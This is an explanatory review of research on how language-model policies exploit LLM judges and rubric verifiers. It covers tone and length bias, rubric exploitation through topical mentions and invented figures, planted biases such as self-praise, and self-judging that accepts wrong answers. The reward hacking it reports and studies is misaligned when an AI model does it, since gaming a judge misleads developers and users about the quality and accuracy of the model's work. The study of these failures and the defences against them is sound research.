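In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in a confident and a hedged version, keeping the content as constant as they could. Half of the submissions had been accepted and half rejected. Six model reviewers read one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. All six rated the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by a ratio ranging from 1.3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version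 higher for 40% of papers, the hedged version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged one.

The effect was mostly a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a further test with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' ratings, while removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A policy trained against these reviewers would therefore gain more from removing hedges than from adding emphatic words.

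The content may not have stayed the same. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is perfect, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so the hedges themselves accounted for part of the shortfall. In one example from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the original says that papers in different styles also differ in quality, and the confident version says that they "invariably" do, which is a stronger claim on the same evidence. A careful reviewer might mark down the hedged versions for expressing doubt about well-supported results, but would then have to mark down the confident ones for overstatement. Two reviewers instead rated the confident versions above the originals.

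Reviewers also commented more favourably on methodology, theory and contribution in the confident versions, so scoring each criterion separately wouldn't necessarily isolate the effect of tone. Close agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee resistance to tone either. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human ratings more closely than any other reviewer did, and more closely than the human reviewers matched one another (0.882 against 0.835 on the same measure).

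The experiment included a second pair of rewrites, one with the varied vocabulary and sentence structure typical of native English writers and one with the narrower range typical of other writers. The ratios for this pair ranged only from 0.9 to 1.3, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, the ratios rose to between 2.2 and 6.8, so a reviewer could detect the difference in style. Both versions were grammatical and of publishable quality, so the experiment doesn't show how these reviewers would treat clumsy English.

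### Writing for one judge and being marked by another

If a policy has learned only one judge's preferences, its advantage should shrink under a different judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on open questions from Swiss law exams. They optimised the answering models' instructions without changing the models themselves. In each of six rounds, the model answered a set of questions, a judge marked the answers, and the model identified where it had lost marks and rewrote its instructions. The version that scored highest on a separate set of questions went into the next round. Of the two judges, Qwen3-32B was lenient and DeepSeek-V3 was strict.

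On 2,541 new questions, instructions optimised for the lenient judge raised its marks by 4.20 to 6.74 points out of 100 across four answering models, and raised the strict judge's marks by 3.50 to 12.06 points. Instructions optimised for the strict judge raised its marks by 2.79 to 5.97 points, but the lenient judge's by only 1.00 to 5.77. For three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher marks to answers written with instructions optimised for the lenient judge than to answers written with instructions optimised for itself.

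Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. The strict judge's criticism led to narrow instructions about particular statutes and types of company that had come up during optimisation, which were of little use elsewhere. The lenient judge's comments led to general outlines for a legal answer, covering the issues, the relevant law, the analysis and the conclusion. Maximising the lowest mark from a panel of three judges worked poorly, gaining 0.79 points on the one model they tried and slightly reducing that model's marks from the strict judge.

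Gains that carry over to a second judge can't come entirely from the first judge's quirks, but they could come from a preference both judges share. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found more detailed and legally plausible analysis. All the improved answers were also longer, and the judges didn't deduct marks for length even when they mentioned it. We can learn little about typical questions from ten chosen for their large gains, and every mark in the main test came from a model. The higher scores may therefore reflect better legal analysis, a shared preference for long, orderly answers, or both.

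### Comparing texts at equal style

A developer who knows that a judge favours length can try to subtract the effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + φ·tanh(L/s) + t)))

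Here q is the difference in strength between the two models, L is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the judge's sensitivity to length. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less, and t allows for instructions that the baseline handles unusually well or badly. Setting L to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

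Suppose a model writes bus cases that are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the regression gives q = −0.2, φ = 1 and t = 0. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the terms add up to 0.56 and the model wins 64% of comparisons. At equal length only q remains, and the model wins 45%. The regression can separate strength from length because the length gap varies between prompts, so it can compare verdicts where the model wrote far more with those where the lengths were close. If the model's cases were always longer by the same amount, the data could not separate the two effects.

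Correcting for length made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Several open models trained on preferences fell in the ranking, including one that dropped eight places and whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues consider these drops consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias.

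The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between two anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Users' votes are an imperfect standard because people also favour convincing answers. Chatbot Arena introduced its own style control in 2024. It adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to a Bradley–Terry regression, then ranks the models as if their answers were equal in those respects.

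The main objection is that such a correction also removes credit that style deserves. If the longer bus cases win because they contain a second survey, the regression still detects only that longer cases win, so it attributes the advantage to φ and the correction removes credit for evidence. Controlling for headings may likewise penalise a model that uses them to make its argument easier to check. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length, and Singhal and colleagues note that greater length may mean more information. To find out how much of the credit for length is undeserved, a developer would have to pad texts without adding content, as Soumik did, and measure how the verdicts change.

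A correction for length can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the poor results to shortness, so the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, although the uncorrected rate was only 3.7%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. They suggest applying the same adjustment to rewards during RLHF, but didn't test it. It would correct only for the features someone had thought to include, so a policy whose reward was adjusted for length and layout could still gain by, for example, deleting "probably".

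## How relevance and other listed criteria are met in letter only

A judge that gives one overall mark has to decide what matters, so length, layout and tone can affect the mark. Rubric-based reinforcement learning aims to reduce their influence. The developer supplies a list of specific criteria for each prompt, and the judge acts as a verifier, checking only whether the text meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of their medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

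Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reward formula. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the text should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets g to 1 if the criterion holds for the text and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = (Σ⁺ w·g + Σ⁻ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

where Σ⁺ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ⁻ those with negative weights. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

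Suppose the rubric for the bus case has four positive criteria. The text should state how many drivers would switch (weight 3), report what happened to traffic in a city with free buses (2), answer the objection that the new passengers would otherwise have walked (2), and state who would pay (1). An accurate text that leaves out the other city scores 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. A text that covers all four but uses invented traffic figures for the other city scores 8 of 8, or 1.00, so training reinforces the invention. If the rubric also has a criterion with weight −4, "contains a false statement", a text gets 4 points for not meeting it. The accurate text then scores 10 of 12, or 0.83, and the text with invented figures scores 8 of 12, or 0.67.

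The order reverses because the 4-point penalty is larger than the 2 points gained from the invented figures, but this requires the verifier to detect them. If it detects them with probability p, the average penalty is 4p points, so the accurate text scores higher on average only if the verifier detects more than half of them.

Undeserved scores can therefore arise in two ways. The verifier may credit a criterion that the text doesn't meet, and a more accurate verifier would make this mistake less often. Or the rubric may omit something that matters, as the four-item version omitted truth, and then even a perfect verifier gives the wrong text full marks. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call it "rubric exploitation" when a text scores well on the criteria while violating their spirit, whichever the cause.

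### Credit for criteria that the text doesn't meet

To separate the two causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained it once against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the texts against the same criteria. On the untrained model's texts, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

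Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine against the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not reduce exploitation.

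A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself show that the policy has learned new exploits. Some of a verifier's mistakes occur at random, and they make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows. The reward curves are clearer evidence. Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose until the end, but the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the same policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

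The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with medical and science experts on a separate set of texts. They used macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1. Since the strong verifier matched the experts as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may have been correct.

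GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. The examples here apply them to the bus case:

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | The criterion asks for a traffic figure and its source, and the text gives only the figure |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | The criterion asks for the claim that free buses cut car trips, and the text merely discusses car trips |
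| Inferred content | 17.9% | The criterion asks who would pay, and the verifier works it out from the word "affordable" |
| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | The criterion asks why drivers would switch, and the text says only that they would |
| Concept substitution | about 8% | The criterion asks about car traffic, and the text reports bus passenger numbers |
| Incomplete enumeration | about 3% | The criterion asks for three cities, and the text names two |

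The most common failure was passing a criterion with several parts when the text met only some of them, even though the verifiers' instructions required it to meet them all. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of failure types was almost the same for both and barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures come from checking text against a rubric, not from one model's blind spots. That is plausible, although a single model wrote all the diagnoses and may have made the mix look more uniform than it was.

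### When being on the subject is enough

Topical alignment is the failure that bears most directly on relevance. The verifier checks whether the text is about the right subject, but not whether it makes the required claim. For example, the sentence "the effect on walking and cycling also deserves careful thought" is on the same subject as the objection that passengers on free buses would otherwise have walked or cycled, but it neither states nor answers that objection. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' terms, the sentence lacks even local relevance because it gives no reason to accept or reject anything, yet it can still earn the 2 points.

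Training can lead a policy to write such sentences. In these experiments the policy never saw the rubric and had to guess the criteria from the prompt. Naming a subject takes one clause, needs no evidence and can hardly be false. If the verifier rewards naming one, the policy can name ten in the space of one proper argument, and some will match a criterion.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a medical case of the same kind. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier passes it.

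To find out how often verifiers do this, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points more than removing the general remarks. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 deleted all the required content. Where it left some, the verifier may have been right to give credit.

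### When the rubric omits what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that training could make texts worse when the verifier was mostly right. They compared the policy trained in medicine against the strong verifier with the model as it had been before training. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's text on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's text on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

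| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is the make-up of the rubrics. Criteria that reward a text for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the average text grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria met rose by 35 percentage points for safety disclaimers and 23 for mentions of a topic, but only 13 for specific assertions, which carried about half the weight. The policy improved most where a stock phrase or passing mention is enough, and relevance would suffer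 if it added subjects to match more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish the cause.

The overall rating fell less under the strong verifier than under the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in the best of the four runs, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy's text only 37.6% of the time.

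These judges had no rubric for the individual prompt, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A sensible reader might apply the same standard, but the instructions also describe the fault that training had produced, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people compare the texts. The size of the preference also depends on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, excluding ties, the majority of the panel favoured the untrained model on 407 and the trained policy on 311.

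*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from separate training runs. The policy trained on the standard rubric reward beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. The researchers used the same instructions for the judge, so their result confirms what the training does but doesn't show whether ordinary readers would object as strongly.

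A quality can suffer even when the rubric lists it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into sub-dimensions and found that some sub-dimension scores systematically fell while the total rose. When scores are summed, a policy can lose points for relevance and still raise its total by gaining more elsewhere. Their remedy compares answers within each dimension separately, and they report steadier improvement in chat, science and medicine.

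### A stopping signal from the policy

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten texts for each of 300 prompts, and calculated how probable those texts were for the same policy with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as probable. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it.

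Texts that a model writes while it can see the rubric make a useful target because they meet most of the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score above 0.38 for texts written without seeing the criteria.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The verifier's reward peaked at or next to the final check in every run, so it gave no warning. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest. In medical runs with the weak verifier and policies of three sizes, stopping at the peak of the verifier's reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points out of 100 on the panel's measure, while stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13.

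The gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric it was given. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Scoring on a changing set of criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Many criteria are also general phrases, such as "well organised", that recur across prompts, so a habit of opening with a bulleted summary can earn points on thousands of prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Rubric Dropout*. Every 20 steps, they scored the policy on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for the proxy score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for the gold score. For an 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240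 and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, a familiar sign of over-optimisation. In science the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then the policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

Their remedy is to drop a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. All the answers to one prompt face the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another. A text's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, but GRPO's scaling cancels that. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

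f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the text's result on it minus the group's average. Suppose f is one half. One text leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With the full rubric both lead by 4. Under dropout, the text that depends on one criterion leads by 4 or by nothing, with equal chances, while the other leads by 1 to 3 points in seven steps out of eight. A broad advantage therefore gives a steadier signal than a single trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as motivation and not as a proven mechanism.

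The average gold scores between steps 400 and 600, in per cent, were as follows:

| Policy size | Medicine, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

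Dropout never made the score worse in this comparison, but nearly every figure comes from a single run. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, with half the criteria dropped, scored 23.1, which eliminates the 3-point gain. The largest policy's 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. It peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric and averaged 57.4% late in training with dropout, so a developer who could recognise the peak would gain more by stopping there than by using dropout. In medicine, criteria that the verifier credited and the gold judge rejected still made up 37.2% of all criteria with dropout, compared with 40.4% without it.

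Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric asks for clear organisation in two wordings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear in only a quarter of steps. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with that weaker second run. In the earlier runs of the same pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

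Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2%), perhaps because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Dropout has a related weakness because it can remove a penalty for falsehood like any other criterion. In the bus example, the accurate text scores higher than the text with invented figures only because of that penalty, so the order reverses whenever dropout removes the penalty alone. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria from dropout, but they didn't try it.

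### Repairing the rubric

Selecting among existing criteria cannot add a missing one. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer is Paris, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a text that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate quality judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric until the text loses marks. A reviewer then checks that the revised rubric keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

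Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad text. The improved rubrics were hardly any longer, so the benefit came from better criteria rather than more of them.

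They also trained policies on 2,000 general chat prompts. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 18.2% using rubrics written in one go. For a stronger policy, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 41.7% using the one-go rubrics, so most of the advantage had gone. Because the win rates are corrected for length, the gains suggest that the policies weren't just padding their answers. The gains don't show how well the rubrics would hold up under the long training that produced the falling gold scores in medicine and science. The method also catches only defects that the attacking model finds and the quality judge detects.

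MetaRubric instead revises the rubric during training, in response to the policy's outputs. It also changes how the verifier gives credit. For each criterion, the verifier rates whether the text satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest rating counts. If a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, a remark that guidelines vary by region can then earn no credit, provided the verifier detects that the question is missing. Between stages, MetaRubric gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, and a model rewrites ambiguous criteria without changing what they require.

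On difficult HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 10.6% after ordinary rubric training and 13.0% with MetaRubric. Removing MetaRubric's checks on content and evidence lowered its score by 1.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a different training algorithm that does not repair the rubric, reached 13.3%, although MetaRubric did better in most other comparisons. A new policy trained from the start on the finished rubric reached only 9.0%, barely above the untrained policy's 8.8%. The repairs seem to depend on matching the criteria to a particular policy's faults as they appear, so a developer would have to repeat them for each policy. Each result comes from a single run.

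Adding negative criteria is simpler, but the developer has to foresee each fault. Ryu and colleagues propose a more general penalty. They treat the ordinary rubric reward as recall, the share of the wanted content that a text covers. To this they add precision, the share of the text's sentences that are both correct and necessary. Their reward, FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weighting, the accurate bus text would score 0.82 if its recall were 0.75 and its precision 0.9. The text that touches on everything would score 0.57 if its recall were 1.00 but its precision only 0.4.

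Policies trained with FORK beat the untrained model in 68.0% of comparisons in medicine and 74.1% on HealthBench, and covered about as much of the rubric as before in much shorter answers. Precision was also higher than with two simpler fixes, one adding general criteria for necessity and correctness to every rubric and the other giving more weight to the rubric's existing negative criteria. But FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to satisfy something in the rubric, so a true and strong argument for free buses would count as padding if the rubric's writer hadn't thought of it.

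Rubrics are especially vulnerable when the honest answer is that nobody knows. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that can't be completed from the evidence supplied, each with a record of which claims the evidence permits. On a selection of 45, adversarial answers exploited even the most resistant set of model-written rubrics 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed the record of permitted claims were never exploited. These rates should be read with caution, because changing only the system that decided what counted as exploitation moved one result between 33.3% and 75.6%, with the same rubrics, answers and judge scores.

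### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

In all these experiments the verifier's biases were mixed together, and nobody knew in advance which one a policy would exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the text against the rubric and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. Because the environment records both parts of the reward, researchers can see when the policy starts to gain the bonus at the expense of the task.

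A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, but the time it took varied widely. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it discovered the favoured words by step 116 and self-praise only by step 478. Wang and colleagues found that the policy discovered a feature sooner if, early in training, the feature was already more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Training for the task then makes the feature more common, so the policy doesn't have to find it by chance. Six cases is a small sample, but length and citations fit the same pattern.

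The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark could miss this decline. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of answers, the policy that had learned to praise itself on the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. These runs show that a bias in the verifier can cause the decline, but the planted bonus was large and easy to collect, so they don't show how quickly a subtler bias would have this effect.

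### From medical answers to persuasive argument

None of these experiments trained a policy to argue a case. The results in chat and instruction following make it unlikely that the failures are limited to medicine and science, but we can't assume the percentages would be the same for persuasive text.

Criteria for arguments leave more for the verifier to decide. One medical criterion requires the answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a careful reader can look for that statement. To apply "Answers the strongest objection", the verifier must decide which objection is strongest, whether the text states it fairly and whether the reply succeeds. Verifiers failed most often on criteria with several parts like this, even when the parts were precise. Topical alignment is also a risk, because a paragraph beginning "Critics may argue" looks like an answer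 to an objection even if it doesn't answer one.

The medical policy's answers became more complete partly by growing to nearly three times the length, which the bus case's 200-word limit rules out. A policy writing the bus case would still be under pressure to touch on many subjects, and could do so by giving each one a sentence. Broad coverage is at least part of what a patient needs from a medical answer, but a case to a council may be stronger if it develops two good reasons than if it mentions eight. A rubric made up mostly of things to include could therefore push the writing in the wrong direction from the start.

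Negative criteria are also likely to help less. A verifier often can't check a survey of drivers the way it can check a well-known medical fact, and advocacy can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose free buses cut traffic in one city and left it unchanged in four others. An argument for free buses that accurately reports the one city and leaves out the other four contains no false statement, so it can still earn 12 points out of 12 under the revised rubric, despite the 4-point penalty for falsehood.

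## Plausible answers and the limits of stronger judges

The case for free buses that mentions only the one favourable city is plausible, because a judge who has only the text finds nothing wrong with it. Whether it is correct depends on how free buses affect traffic. A judge with an answer key can test correctness directly, but a judge without one, which researchers call reference-free, can rely only on how the answer looks and what it can work out for itself.

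Plausible claims are usually correct, because most false claims conflict with something a well-read judge knows, but some don't. If an argument for free buses claims that free fares cut car trips by 90% in a distant city, the judge will probably doubt it. But the judge has no grounds to doubt a figure of 12%, even if the writer invented that too, so training that rewards acceptance reinforces invented figures like this one. Measuring how often this happens requires questions with known answers, so most of the experiments use school mathematics and short programs, and applying their results to persuasive prose involves some guesswork.

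### When the judge reads the answer first

Anchoring is a bias in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found the same effect in experiments on language models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed model judges an earlier score as background information, and the judges' ratings moved towards it. On industry data with human labels, an earlier wrong label reversed about 10% of correct verdicts and blocked 48% of error corrections.

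A candidate answer can have a similar effect. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so if that text includes a worked solution, the judge's own working tends to follow the same steps to the same result. The judge then compares the answer with a near copy of it and finds that they agree.

Zhou measured the consequences on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself, without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran the whole cycle twice. A program also compared each final answer with the known one, but the results of this hidden check were never used in a prompt or in training.

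Training on the judge's reward raised the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 new problems from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answer instead, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from the judge's reward rather than the training method. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding doesn't explain the rise. They were neatly laid out but contained bad arithmetic.

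Selection alone produced the same result. Zhou had a smaller Qwen3 model write sixteen programs for each of 120 coding problems, then had the same model act as judge and pick the ones it rated highest. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem, and by 59 points with sixteen to choose from. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests barely rose, from 27% to 29%.

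### How large the gap can become

The gap between what a judge accepts and what is correct follows from three quantities. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

acceptance rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy a gives

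gap = (1 − a)f − a·m

In one of Zhou's three runs, the trained policy had an accuracy of about 0.20. The judge accepted 90.6% of its wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of its correct ones, so the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The average gap over the three runs was 0.735.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, because f is then 1 and m is 0, which makes the gap 1 − a. The policy started with an accuracy of 0.209, so its ceiling was 0.791, and training had brought the gap most of the way there. When Zhou let the same model write out its reasoning, its starting accuracy was 0.836, so the ceiling was 0.164, and the gap reached only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered with an accuracy of 0.893, the gap was slightly negative.

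The ceiling that Zhou calls falsifiable is mostly arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The experiments show that training against a judge can come close to this ceiling, but they rely on the assumption that accuracy stays where it started. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small policy against a weak judge until the judge accepted nearly every answer, while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy was 0.91, well above the maximum of 0.67 implied by the starting accuracy.

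A bad judge can still have a small gap, because its false negatives can cancel its false positives. On the coding problems, Zhou gave a Llama judge a strict prompt, and in one test it rejected every wrong program but also about 90% of the correct ones. With a more lenient prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs. The wording changed how many programs the judge accepted but didn't make it better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

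The formula also shows that a judge is most exposed when many of the policy's answers are wrong, because the policy then has more errors to disguise. This is often the case in persuasive writing, where a policy may have to argue for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Every such text that the judge accepts as sound adds to the gap.

### Larger judges

An obvious response is to use a judge that knows more than the policy. Zhou had other models rate the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers from before and after training, without training the policy against any of them:

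| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of the judge it was trained against. The larger Qwen models accepted fewer wrong answers, but the 14-billion-parameter one still accepted more than three quarters of them.

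This is a single-author preprint, and its main setting is artificial. To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and had it return a final answer and a brief trace. The effect also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

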